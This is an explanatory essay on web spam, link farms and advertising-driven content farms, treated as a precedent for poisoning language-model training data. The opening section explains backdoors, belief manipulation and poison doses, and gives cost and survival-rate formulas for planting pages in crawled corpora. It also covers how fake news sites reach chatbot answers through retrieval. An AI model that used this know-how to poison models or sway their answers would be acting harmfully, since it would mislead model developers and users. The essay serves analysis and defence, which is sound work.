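# Content farms and search-engine spam as a precedent for poisoning AI training data

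## How web pages become training data, and what counts as spam, a content farm and poisoning

Web spam is pages or links that people publish mainly to gain an undeserved place in search results. The practice is almost as old as search engines. Content farms, which are closely related, produce cheap articles in bulk to attract search traffic and advertising money. Crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and public archives, pick up this material along with other pages. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, largely on text from such crawls.

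That overlap has raised concern about data poisoning, which means placing text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Spammers have filled the web with pages for thirty years and crawlers have gathered many of them, so perhaps someone with a political or commercial aim could alter a model by publishing large numbers of pages. Whether the history of spam supports that inference depends on how web pages become training data and on what counts as spam, a content farm or poisoning.

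### From a published page to a trained model

In a hypothetical example, a new website publishes a 400-word article claiming that one brand of printer outlasts another. The site's owner hopes that language models will repeat the claim.

A web page can become training data only after a crawler downloads it. Crawlers find most pages by following links from pages they already know. The non-profit Common Crawl runs the largest public crawl, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) dates its archive to 2008. Common Crawl reports that each crawl covers about three billion pages, that its crawler obeys robots.txt (a file in which a site owner states what automated visitors may fetch), and that it gives priority to sites close to the well-linked core of the web. The crawler may take a long time to reach a new site that nobody links to, or may never reach it. Paris (2026) observes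 in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later step can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. AI companies also run their own crawlers, which may differ from Common Crawl's in scope and frequency.

If the crawler fetches the printer page, Common Crawl stores the raw response, including the code, in one archive file and the plain text in another. According to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), the plain-text version often includes all the text on a page, which can lower the quality of anything built from it. Common Crawl does not alter the raw files after writing them, so the archived copy stays even if the owner deletes the article the next morning.

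*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an archive of this kind as full of duplicated pages, leftover code, hate-speech forums and adult sites. Developers therefore run it through a curation pipeline, which extracts the text, checks the language, removes duplicates and near-duplicates, and applies quality filters (rules or trained classifiers that keep or drop a document by its surface features). None of these steps checks whether the printer claim is true. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the filters were not designed to detect hostile text. The documents that remain form the pretraining corpus. Many well-known corpora start from Common Crawl and differ mainly in their filtering, so the same page can end up in one developer's corpus but not another's.

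Software then splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token from the ones before it, and every prediction slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on much smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and answers safely. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies often check these smaller sets by hand, while nobody can verify trillions of tokens of web text. That makes pretraining the easier stage for an attacker to reach, but the attacker's text must have an effect that lasts through fine-tuning.

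The page can drop out at each stage before training, so the chances multiply. Graf and colleagues write this out for text that an attacker posts on other people's pages, for instance as a comment under a blog post:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first term is the chance that the attacker can place text on the page, the second that the text survives crawling and extraction, and the third that the filters keep it. Graf and colleagues drew their candidate pages from ones that Common Crawl had already collected, so their formula needs no term for the crawler's visit. For an attacker who owns the website, the first term is 1, but the formula needs another term for the chance that the crawler visits. Suppose the crawler fetches 2,000 of 10,000 planted pages, extraction preserves the text of 1,800, and the filters keep 180. The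 survival rate, the share of planted pages that remain after curation, is then 1.8%.

### Spam, link farms and content farms

*Web Spam Taxonomy*, the standard early treatment by the Stanford computer scientists Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, defines spamming as any deliberate action meant to make a search engine rank a page as more relevant or important than its true value justifies. In its opening example, the second result of a search for "Kaiser pharmacy" came from a dictionary site with thousands of pages, each repeating the same content and linking to dozens of other pages.

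This definition depends on what a page deserves, which is hard to measure. Search Engine Roundtable's *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* (2004) asked whether, under this definition, a company that adds a keyword to a page title would be a spammer. *Adversarial Web Search* takes a narrower definition from Fetterly and colleagues, in which only pages that have no informational value and exist to lure searchers are spam. Google defines spam by deception and manipulation instead. An older version of its policy covered only content designed to rank highly, while the current one also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google Search.

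A link farm is a set of pages or sites that exist to raise a target's search rank by linking to it. It works because search engines treat a link as a sign that the linked page is important. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) distinguishes pages that spammers fully control from those they can only partly change, such as a blog that accepts comments. Someone poisoning AI training data can likewise build websites or post on other people's.

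A content farm is a publisher that produces large numbers of cheap articles chosen to attract search traffic and advertising income. In the newest kind, AI writes the articles. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites and licenses its data to advertisers and technology firms, calls a site an AI content farm if AI produced a substantial portion of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that humans wrote it. The company's public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), also requires strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. A newsroom that carefully edits its stories but does not disclose that AI drafted most of them would meet the first definition and not the second. However, NewsGuard published the same total under both definitions in March 2026, so the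 difference may matter less in practice than the wording suggests.

What the publisher wants, and whom the pages mislead, separates these types better than how the pages look.

| Type | What the publisher wants | Whom it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Link farm | A higher rank for some other page | The search engine |
| Content farm | Visitors from search, and the advertising income they bring | The search engine, where thin articles outrank better ones |
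| AI content farm | Advertising income or persuasion | Readers, about who wrote the text; advertisers, about where their money goes |
| Pages published as poison | A change in a model's behaviour | The model and its developer, and later the model's users |

A search engine or a model is "misled" only in the loose sense that its formula gives weight to a page its engineers would rather ignore. Advertisers are misled more literally, because automated systems place their advertisements without regard to a site's quality. Well-known brands therefore fund these sites unintentionally, as Sadeghi and colleagues explain. One owner can run several of these operations at once.

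### Poison, and pollution without intent

Poisoning takes two main forms. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, such as answering with gibberish, that the model shows only when a chosen trigger phrase appears. Belief manipulation makes a model favour a claim, a product or a side in ordinary use without needing a trigger, so it can affect any user who asks about the topic. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of always recommending HP printers over Epson or asserting that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The invented printer page is also belief manipulation.

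The poison dose is the amount of poisoned text in the corpus, which researchers state either as a share of tokens or as a number of documents. Zhang and colleagues mostly use a share of 0.1%, or one billion tokens in a corpus of one trillion. At 500 tokens a page, that is two million pages, and a corpus ten times larger would need twenty million. Larger corpora are therefore harder to poison if the effect depends on the share of tokens, but not if it depends on the number of documents. Only training experiments can determine which measure matters.

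Poisoning requires intent, but a corpus can fill with spam that nobody meant as poison. The archive does not record why somebody published a page, and the filters do not check for motive. A casino promoter who published thousands of pages in 2012 to climb Google's rankings was not trying to influence language models, but his text may have stayed in an archive until a developer trained a model on it.

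Pollution of this kind differs from poisoning in its consistency as well as its motive. Thousands of spammers promote rival casinos, pills and loans, so their claims conflict, while a poisoner repeats one claim. Spam in a corpus is good evidence that low-quality pages get through, but much weaker evidence that they changed any particular answer.

### Two borderline sites

A legal how-to site might have fifty thousand short articles on tasks such as descaling kettles and folding fitted sheets. An editor picked each topic because people search for it. Everything in the articles is true, but very little of it is useful. The site is clearly a content farm, but it is much less clear that it is spam. It is not spam under Fetterly and colleagues' definition, since the articles hold some information. Under Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition, it is spam only to the extent that the owner seeks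 higher ranks than the articles deserve, and a thin page might deserve first place for a question that nobody else has answered. Google's category of "scaled content abuse" fits best. It covers generating many pages primarily to manipulate rankings, with little or no value to users, but the owner could dispute both the motive and the lack of value.

This site doesn't count as poisoning under any of the definitions, because its owner isn't trying to influence a model. It may still carry more weight in a training corpus than crude spam does. Graf and colleagues note that developers typically train quality classifiers on proxies for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value, and a tidy, instructive article about kettles could score well on these.

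A propaganda site with hundreds of articles and almost no visitors has failed to persuade people. If its owner never tried to win search rank, it is not web spam. It can still be an AI content farm, since NewsGuard's criteria do not mention audience size and the company counts sites that exist to spread propaganda. Whether it is also poison depends on the owner's intent, which outsiders can rarely see. Low traffic could mean that the owner wanted human readers and did not find them, or that the owner published for machines from the start. Mass publishing intended to influence language models is called LLM grooming.

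Low traffic would not keep the site out of a corpus either. Common Crawl prioritizes sites by links, so a few links from better-connected sites might be enough to get it crawled. A link farm could then get pages into an archive even if they never ranked well in search results.

### Training and retrieval

Published pages can also reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the live web while it responds and summarises what it finds. Retrieval does not change the model's weights.

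NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes a case in which a website's content fairly clearly reached a chatbot through live search rather than training data. On 15 September 2026 an unknown operator set up a group of websites, including the Kalamazoo Beacon, which presented itself as a local news outlet and published 16 stories, all about one candidate for the US House. Less than two weeks before the November election, NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in that Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Beacon's candidate at the top of its answer and linked to the site. A few weeks is very little time for a page to pass through an archive, curation, pretraining and fine-tuning into a released product, and the link also suggests a live search. NPR put each question only once, and chatbot answers vary, but one such answer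 is enough to show that content can reach a chatbot this way.

The two routes call for different remedies. If a search provider drops a site from its results, the site should stop affecting later answers. Text that has shaped a model's weights continues to affect the model after the site is gone, and Graf and colleagues warn that repairing the model may require retraining it from scratch. Spammers' existing skills are also more useful for retrieval, which relies on search, so their techniques for getting a page to rank apply almost directly. Search rank has no direct role in pretraining, where a page only needs to be fetched and pass the filters.

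### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting poisoning at scale, on the strength of what spammers have already done, comes down to four claims:

1. Anyone can mass-produce web pages cheaply.
2. Crawlers collect those pages along with the rest of the web.
3. Curation filters leave some of them in the corpus.
4. A small dose of poisoned text is enough to change a model.

Graf and colleagues reason that an attacker who needs *n* poisoned documents in the final corpus must plant about *n*/*p*, where *p* is the probability that each one gets there. If each page costs *c* to make and host, the total cost is *c* × *n*/*p*. With an invented survival rate of 1.8% and a cost of ten cents a page, getting 1,000 documents into the corpus would take about 56,000 published pages and cost about $5,600.

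The history of spam is most relevant to *c*, because people have been buying and selling pages for decades. It is less relevant to *p*, because spammers shaped their pages to suit ranking formulas, and a quality filter measures other things. It provides almost no evidence about *n*, which link farmers had no reason to measure.

The claims must also hold for the same pages. The text that is cheapest to produce is repetitive, and deduplication is designed to remove repetition. Text varied and fluent enough to get through filtering costs more to produce, or did until language models could write it. The amount of poisoned text needed may also depend on the attacker's aim. An attacker can choose a backdoor's trigger phrase so that it appears nowhere else in the corpus, while a claim about printers has to compete with the honest reviews on the web.

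## Link farms and the first spam detectors, 1995–2006

The search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages mainly by the words on them, so site owners added the words people searched for. By 1996 the practice was called spamdexing. A high ranking brought traffic and, for shops, sales. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) cites a finding that about 80% of search-engine users looked at no more than the first three pages of results, at a time when American online sales came to $69.2 billion a year.

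### Tricks with words

Keyword stuffing means padding a page with popular search terms, often irrelevant to its subject, so that it matches more searches. Ntoulas and colleagues found pages that ran words together, as in "freemp3", to match searches typed without the space.

A page stuffed with keywords looks odd to visitors, so spammers hid the keywords by printing them in the background colour or putting them in parts of the code that browsers do not display. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a pornography site that adds thousands of invisible keywords, most of them unrelated to sex, and so turns up in searches on other topics.

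With cloaking, a server detects search engines' crawlers and sends them a different page from the one it sends people. If it treats an archive's crawler the same way, the archive stores a page that no human reader saw.

A doorway page is designed to rank for one search and send the visitor to a different site. Spammers made these pages in batches. *Content evaluation*, a 2006 patent application by the Microsoft researchers Manasse, Fetterly and Najork, describes spammers who generate large numbers of slightly different pages, hoping that one will rank highly.

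### PageRank and why it invited link farms

In 1998 Google's founders and two colleagues published a way of ranking pages that did not depend on their words. PageRank scores a page by the links that point to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score. On a web of n pages, the score of a page p is:

r(p) = β × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − β)/n

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of links on q. The damping factor β is usually 0.85. The formula describes a person surfing the web at random, who follows a link on the current page with probability β and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends on it. If every page has at least one outgoing link, the scores add up to 1 and the average score is 1/n.

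Gyöngyi and colleagues recall that people at first considered PageRank very hard to spam, because a small local change to the links barely moves scores across the web. But the last term of the formula gives every page a fixed share, (1 − β)/n, regardless of its links. Somebody who publishes a million pages controls a million of these shares and can use links to send most of their value to one page.

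In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) calculated how much a spammer gains from a link farm. Suppose the spammer owns one target page and m supporting pages, where each supporting page links only to the target and the target links back to all of them. Let y be the target's PageRank, and x the PageRank that reaches it through links from outside the farm.

1. Each supporting page receives an equal part of what the target passes on, βy/m, plus its fixed share, (1 − β)/n.
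2. Each supporting page has only one link, so it passes β times its whole score to the target.
3. Adding up all m pages gives y = x + βm × [βy/m + (1 − β)/n], or y = x + β²y + β(1 − β)(m/n).
4. Solving for y gives:

y = x/(1 − β²) + (β/(1 + β)) × (m/n)

This leaves out the target's own fixed share, which adds only about half of an average page's score.

With β = 0.85, a web of one billion pages and a farm of one million, the second term is 0.459 × 0.001, or about 0.00046. An average page scores one billionth, so the farm gives its target about 460,000 times the average score without any outside links. Each supporting page adds a little under half of an average page's score. The farm also multiplies the score that any outside links contribute by 1/(1 − 0.7225), or about 3.6.

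The links back to the supporting pages account for much of this increase because they keep the score circulating inside the farm. If the target had no outgoing links, the same million pages would give it only β(1 − β)(m/n), about 127,500 times the average.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that a link farm of a given size gives its target page the highest score when the supporting pages link only to the target, the target links only to supporting pages, and all outside links go to the target. They say that spammers already used all the techniques they analysed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* (2005) also dismissed the methods as old, but its writer had stopped reading after the introduction.

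Spammers could also pool their farms. In one arrangement, each target page links to all the other targets instead of back to its own supporting pages, so the score that would have gone back to those pages stays among the targets. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina consider ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 supporting pages each. By their formulas, pooling raises the smallest farm's target from about 460 times the average score to about 4,150 times, and the largest farm's from about 4,600 to about 5,200. Every farm's target gains, and the smallest farm's gains most. If the targets link to each other in a ring instead, the owner of the largest farm loses score and would do better alone, or could charge the others for staying. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that some alliances on the web are based on a financial agreement between a client and a service provider.

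Search engines combined PageRank with other measures, so a high score did not guarantee first place, but it helped enough to be worth buying. When Eiron and colleagues calculated PageRank for 100 million pages in 2004, 11 of the top 20 addresses were pornographic, and all 11 seemed to have got there through the same kind of link manipulation.

### What a farm needed from the rest of the web

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list the costs that limit a farm's size, but put no prices on them: domain registration, hosting, hardware and the owner's time. A page adds nothing to the target's score until the search engine's crawler has fetched it. One outside link to the target is enough for the crawler to find the whole farm, since the target links to all the supporting pages. Alternatively, the owner could give every page its own domain, since engines usually crawled all the domains in the registrars'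 databases, but would then have to pay for each one.

Links from outside a farm were valuable because they added to its score and led crawlers to it. Spammers could post these links themselves in web directories, on message boards and under blog posts. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call them hijacked links. A spammer could only try to get them on as many high-scoring pages as possible.

The formula shows why spammers bothered. Suppose a popular blog post has 1,000 times the average PageRank and 50 links on it, one of them in a spammer's comment. That link passes on 0.85 × 1,000/50, or 17 times an average page's score. The farm multiplies this by 3.6, which raises the target's score by about 61 times the average. The spammer would need about 133 more supporting pages to get the same effect, whereas a comment takes seconds to post and software can post thousands.

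In January 2005 Google introduced a tag, rel="nofollow", which blog software could add automatically to every link in a comment. Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN Search agreed to honour it. Search engines that honour the tag give the linked page no credit for the link. This was meant to stop comment spam by removing the reward for it.

The nofollow tag kept links in comments from raising a site's search ranking on blogs that used it, but it did not remove the incentive to post spam. Many blogs ran older software that did not add the tag, and posting took so little effort that spammers had little reason to check for it first. A comment could also still bring clicks from people. The tag does not affect a comment's text, which can still end up in a training corpus.

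### Looking for statistical outliers

Search companies employed people to look for spam pages, and stopped crawling the ones they found. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe this work as expensive and slow. From 2004 to 2006, researchers mostly looked for ways to identify spam using only a small amount of human judgement.

Microsoft researchers Fetterly, Manasse and Najork observed that software makes pages differently from people. For *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, they measured properties of pages in a large crawl, plotted the distribution of each property and examined the outliers. For example, the number of pages normally falls smoothly as the number of links per page rises. If a program generates 100,000 pages with exactly 1,200 links each, the curve has a spike at 1,200.

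In their patent application, Manasse and colleagues describe similar tests for other properties:

- **Host names.** Spammers often generated web addresses automatically, and these tend to be long and full of dots, dashes and digits.
- **Machines.** A travel spammer might link to belgium.sometravelagency.com, holland.sometravelagency.com and dozens more, all of which run on one computer. Dividing the number of host names that a page links to by the number of machines behind them gives a ratio, and a high ratio suggests that the apparently independent sites have one owner.
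- **Page length.** If all the pages on a server have almost the same number of words, a template probably produced them.
- **Change and duplication.** The researchers also looked at how much a page's content changed between downloads, and at large clusters of nearly identical pages.

*Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* describes the outliers as "highly likely" to be spam, but Manasse and colleagues acknowledge that blogging communities and hosts of personal pages also put enormous numbers of host names on one machine. A fixed threshold would therefore catch them too.

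It is much harder to say how much spam the outlier tests miss, because they don't flag pages within the normal range. *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), a blog summary of the 2004 research, reports hand checks of ordinary samples. In a set of 150 million addresses, which the team crawled repeatedly from November 2002 to February 2003, 61 of 751 sampled pages were spam, or 8.1%. In a separate crawl of 429 million pages from the summer of 2002, 37 of 535 sampled pages were spam, or 6.9%. These figures measure how common spam was, not how much of it the tests found.

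Ntoulas and colleagues later sampled pages that Microsoft's search crawler had collected in August 2004, when it already used many of the outlier tests to discard or downgrade spam. Spam still made up 13.8% of the pages in their English sample. Their judges may have been stricter than those for the earlier crawl, and spam may have grown since then, but a lot of it was clearly getting past the tests.

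Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina thought that tests for regularity found large machine-made link farms but often missed the irregular ones built by more sophisticated spammers, whose pages ranked higher.

### TrustRank

Gyöngyi and colleagues, at Stanford and Yahoo, tried instead to identify good sites. They assumed that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because somebody who runs a useful site has little reason to. If a person vouches for a few sites, the sites those link to are probably good, and so are the sites linked from there, though with less certainty at each step.

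TrustRank is PageRank with one change. In the ordinary formula the random surfer can jump to any page. In TrustRank the jumps go only to a hand-checked set of seed sites:

t = β × T × t + (1 − β) × d

Here t is the list of all trust scores, T describes the links, and d gives each seed an equal share and every other site zero. Adding a million pages to a link farm brings it no trust, because new pages no longer receive the fixed share of score that link farms relied on. The farm can gain trust only through links that lead from the seeds, directly or through other sites.

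To choose the seeds, the team grouped the AltaVista search engine's full August 2003 crawl into 31 million sites and looked for sites from which many others could be reached. The top of the resulting list contained a lot of spam, since some spammers had copied an entire web directory to make themselves look well connected. The team took the top 25,000 sites, dropped any that no major directory listed, and was left with about 7,900. One researcher examined the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178. He accepted only sites with an identifiable institution behind them, such as a university, government body or company, partly because such sites were less likely to turn bad later.

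To test the method, the team divided all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank, and sampled 50 sites from each. The top group had 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million, so the sample leans heavily towards prominent sites. Of the 1,000 sampled, 748 were usable, of which 613 were good and 135 were spam.

TrustRank kept spam out of the top of the ranking much better than PageRank did. Nearly 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth groups. The five highest TrustRank groups contained almost no spam.

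TrustRank is less effective at separating good sites from spam lower in its ranking. If a search engine kept only the sites in the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% of the sampled sites it kept would be good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. It would keep only 55% of the good sites, and the same figures imply that it would also keep about two-fifths of the spam. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gives these a score of zero unless they are seeds.

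None of this mattered much for search engines, because hardly anyone sees results that far down. It would matter more to someone building a training corpus, who wants text from millions of obscure sites and can't just keep spam off the first page of results.

One person judged the seed sites, after learning from professional spam hunters, and 178 institutional sites can't represent every subject or language. *Topical TrustRank*, a follow-up paper, points to unrepresentative seeds and a bias towards large communities of sites. The assumption that good pages rarely link to spam also fails wherever strangers can post. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spam links on message boards, and the "honey pot", a site that offers something useful, such as copies of software manuals, to attract honest links and then passes the benefit on to spam pages.

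Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina later described a way to use trust to find spam directly. They calculated each site's ordinary PageRank, then recalculated it with random jumps only to known good sites. A site that loses most of its score in the second calculation probably got that score from a link farm. The method flagged 25,000 of the 31 million AltaVista sites, and about 95% of those were targets of very large link farms. This figure does not measure how many smaller farms the method missed.

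### Reading the page itself

The work closest to modern corpus filtering made almost no use of links. Ntoulas and colleagues drew a random sample of 17,168 English pages from 105 million crawled in August 2004 and labelled each one by hand. They counted 2,364 spam pages, or 13.8%. The share varied widely by domain. About 70% of the sampled .biz pages were spam, and none of the .edu pages were.

They then looked for features of the text that separated the two groups. Some were very simple.

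| Feature | Typical page | Suspicious value | Spam among pages with that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the title | About 5 | 24 or more | More than half |
| Average word length | 5 letters | 8 letters | Half |
| Compression ratio | 2.1 | 4.0 or more | 70% |

A page's compression ratio is its original size divided by its compressed size. Compression replaces repeated passages with short references to the first copy, so a repetitive page has a high ratio.

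Another feature measures how ordinary the wording is. The researchers counted how often every run of three words occurred across the whole collection, which gives each run a probability P. For a page with k such runs, the score is:

−(1/k) × Σ log P

A page scores high if it consists of rare word combinations, like those produced by picking random words from a dictionary. It scores very low if it consists of extremely common combinations, which can come from repetition. Spam was more frequent at both ends of the range.

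The best single feature, compression, found only 27.9% of the spam and misjudged 12% of all pages. The researchers therefore trained a decision tree, a program that classifies a page through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. They trained it on nine-tenths of the pages, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every page had been in a test set. The tree found 82.1% of the spam.

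Boosting, which builds several trees in turn and gives more weight to the pages that earlier trees got wrong, raised the share of spam pages caught to 86.2%, or 2,037 of 2,364. The combined classifier misjudged 526 pages, 3.1% of the total. It missed 327 spam pages and wrongly flagged 199 legitimate ones. Calling every page legitimate would have given an error rate of 13.8%.

The test covered only spam from one month of 2004. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same kind of pages, before spammers had a chance to respond to it. It still missed about one spam page in seven.

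### What the detectors depended on

Most of the traces these methods used came from spammers saving money. A million pages built from one template had identical link counts, and a thousand sites hosted on one computer shared an IP address. Copied text compressed unusually well, and random text contained word combinations that nobody writes. A spammer could remove any of these traces by spending more on each page, so the detectors mostly raised the cost of a page that could pass. Some spammers had already begun to do this, generating pages from grammatical sentences so that the summaries in search results looked normal. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina expected farm owners to make their farms less regular and accept a slightly lower rank as a result.

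TrustRank relied on links from reputable sites, which spammers found harder to fake because those sites were reluctant to link to them. Most filters for AI training data have no equivalent. Links matter only at an earlier stage, when Common Crawl uses a measure called harmonic centrality to choose which sites to fetch first. In 2006, a spammer who wanted varied, readable text generally had to steal it or pay somebody to write it.

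## Content farms paid by advertising, 2006–2012

Demand Media, a company in Santa Monica, California, built a business on paying people to write. It began operating in May 2006 by buying the how-to site eHow and the domain-name registrar eNom, according to its share-offering document, quoted in Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010). By mid-2010 it owned about two million articles. It sold shares to the public in January 2011, so it had to publish its output, income and losses, which owners of spam sites seldom do.

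MediaShift (2010) names two forerunners of Demand Media, About.com and Weblogs Inc., which employed large teams to write about popular search terms. Demand Media went further by estimating what an article would earn before anyone wrote it.

### From a search query to an article

WNYC Studios describes software that found the most popular search terms and compared them with the keywords advertisers were paying for. According to a 2009 Wired profile quoted in Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?*, one executive's favourite result was that people were searching for where to donate a car in Dallas and advertisers were bidding $15 to $20 a click for "donate a car". The executive said that 17% of people click on an advertisement when they see the word "car", and that few other pages covered the topic.

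People then turned the software's keywords into headlines at 8 cents each, according to Computerwoche. Freelancers picked titles from an online list and submitted drafts. Editors checked the language, facts and references, and a program looked for plagiarism, according to Demand Media's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2011.

Demand Media usually paid $15 for an article of several hundred words and $30 for a video, according to CNNMoney's *Unprofitable Demand Media files for IPO* (2010). *Demand Media's Library* (2010), a freelancer's blog post, describes trying to finish each article in about 20 minutes, which would earn $45 an hour. But the company had more than 10,000 contributors, who averaged about one item every two days, so most must have treated it as occasional work. Demand Media acknowledged that a weak job market and newspaper layoffs had helped it recruit.

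Computerwoche reported an output of 4,000 articles and videos a day in 2009. The offering document, which The Domains (2010) quotes, gives a daily average of more than 5,700 for the second quarter of 2010. At $15 each, the writing alone would cost about $85,000 a day, or $31 million a year.

### The break-even sum

An article pays for itself when:

V × R/1,000 ≥ C

In 2010 Demand Media earned $13.45 from advertising per thousand views on its own sites, so an article that cost $15 to produce needed about 1,115 views (15/13.45 × 1,000) over its lifetime to recover its cost. Over five years, that is fewer than one view a day.

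The required number was so low because the articles kept their value. A news story loses most of its readers within days, but every year people search for how to change golf spikes. The best topics needed very few readers. If 17% of visitors to the Dallas page clicked on an advertisement worth $15, six views would cover the writer's fee, before Google took its share. That is a salesman's example, though, and the average income of about 1.3 cents a view is a better guide.

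Based on published figures, the average article appears to have earned back its fee. Demand Media attributed about 31% of its 2011 revenue of $325 million, or roughly $101 million, to eHow. In early 2012 eHow had just over three million articles and 160,000 videos, so each item brought in about $32 on average that year, though popular pages probably earned far more than the rest.

The other figure is the 58% annual return that the company reported on articles it published on eHow between July and September 2008. This is the discount rate at which the articles' discounted income up to June 2010 equals their initial cost. A $15 article would earn that return by bringing in about $14.50 at the end of each of two years. Demand Media chose which batch to report, and it warned in its annual report that such calculations depend on estimates of both cost and income.

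Even so, the company as a whole lost money every year from 2007 to 2011. The $15 fee did not cover editing, software, advertising sales or the cost of the businesses the company had bought.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of its own sites | 6.8 billion | 8.2 billion | 10.4 billion |
| Income per 1,000 views of its own sites | $10.69 | $13.45 | $15.14 |
| Content and media revenue | $108 million | $153 million | $205 million |
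| Domain-registration revenue | $91 million | $100 million | $119 million |
| Net loss | $22.5 million | $5.3 million | $18.5 million |

Demand Media's accounting also made its content look cheap. Fortune (2010) reported that the company spread the cost of each article over five years, which other online publishers apparently did not do, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into the practice. Four-fifths of an article's cost was therefore recorded after its first year. If articles stopped attracting readers before the five years were up, the company would have recorded profits it never made.

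Income per view also depended on where an article ran. Demand Media supplied content and other services to hundreds of customers' websites, where it earned only $3.20 per thousand views in 2010. At that rate, a $15 article would need about 4,700 views to cover its cost.

### Associated Content and sites made for advertising

Associated Content, which Yahoo bought in 2010, let contributors propose their own topics and paid them partly by the number of views their articles drew. This shifted some of the loss on unread articles from the publisher to the writers. Demand Media paid for every accepted article, so it had to predict demand correctly.

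Smaller operators avoided paying writers at all. In *Fashion Crimes*, Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011) studied sites made for AdSense, Google's advertising service, which exist almost solely to show advertisements. One of them, eworldpost.com, showed only eight words of its article on the opening screen. The site had appeared in results for 549 trending search terms.

The researchers ran automated searches for such terms on Google and Yahoo from July 2010 to April 2011. They found 629 of these sites, and at least one appeared in the results for 77% of the terms. Most of the sites copied snippets from search engines, loaded other people's pages in a frame, or published lightly altered text from elsewhere.

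Moore and colleagues could not see the sites' accounts, so they estimated the income. They combined each site's position in the results with the popularity of the search term and earlier data on how often people click on each position. This gave 4.28 million visits a month for all the sites together. They then added up the expected income from three kinds of advertising:

- **Pay-per-click.** 94% of visits went to sites with these advertisements. Assuming that 2% of visitors clicked, at $0.97 a click, this brings in about 1.8 cents a visit.
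- **Banners.** 53% of visits went to sites with banners, which paid $5.29 per thousand displays. This adds about 0.3 cents a visit.
- **Affiliate links.** 33% of visits went to sites with links that pay a commission on sales. Assuming again that 2% clicked, at an average of 26.5 cents a click, this adds about 0.2 cents.

Total income is 2.3 cents a visit, or $97,637 a month, before server costs and Google's usual 32% fee on advertising income. The largest group of connected sites, 193 of them, ran on 155 servers that cost about $140 a month each, or $21,700 in all.

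The income would average about $155 a month per site, but a few sites drew most of the visits, so many of the others probably earned less than the price of a server. The business made sense for an owner who ran many sites and also used the servers for other purposes. The estimate covers only traffic from trending searches. It could be several times too high or too low because it assumes a 2% click rate, which comes from one Google employee's remark about advertising in general.

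These sites still behaved like the link farms of 2004. The 193 sites in the largest group linked to one another, and seven networks hosted 130 of them.

### Why the spam detectors missed paid writing

Demand Media's articles had few of the features that earlier spam detectors relied on. Thousands of people wrote them, so length and wording varied. Grammatical, original prose does not compress unusually well and contains few improbable word combinations. The titles looked normal too. "How to change golf spikes", a video title that Poynter mentions, has five words, the typical title length in the sample that Ntoulas and colleagues labelled in 2004.

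Methods based on trust would probably have favoured Demand Media, because the San Francisco Chronicle and USA Today used its content on their own websites, and TrustRank was based on the assumption that established institutions seldom link to bad pages. The company also had no need to hide anything, since paying a freelancer to answer a common question is ordinary publishing. Other operators broke search engines' rules or the law by buying links or hacking other people's sites.

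Moore and colleagues met the same difficulty when they built a detector for sites made for advertising. Their classifier used a site's internal links, its external links and whether it carried advertisements. They had identified five kinds of suspect site in a sample they checked by hand, and the fifth consisted of shoddy articles on popular topics, apparently written by people. They left this kind out because including it would have made the classifier flag too many legitimate sites. It is hard to tell from the page whether a badly written article came from a paid freelancer or an enthusiast.

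Google also had a financial interest in these pages. Demand Media received 29% of its 2010 revenue through advertising and content agreements with Google, and 81% of the sites that Moore and colleagues studied carried Google's advertisements. But poor results could drive people away from Google's search engine, which was worth far more to the company than these pages.

### Panda

On 24 February 2011 Google announced a change to its rankings, later known as Panda, that noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) says the change lowered sites that added little value, copied other sites or were "just not very useful", and raised those with original research, reporting or analysis.

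Google did not explain in the announcement how the new ranking worked, but two of its engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, described it to Wired the following month. Google had shown sites to outside raters and asked them questions such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card. Engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the sites raters trusted from the ones they did not, and used these features to score unrated sites. The score applied to a whole site, so a large number of weak articles could lower the ranking of good ones on the same site.

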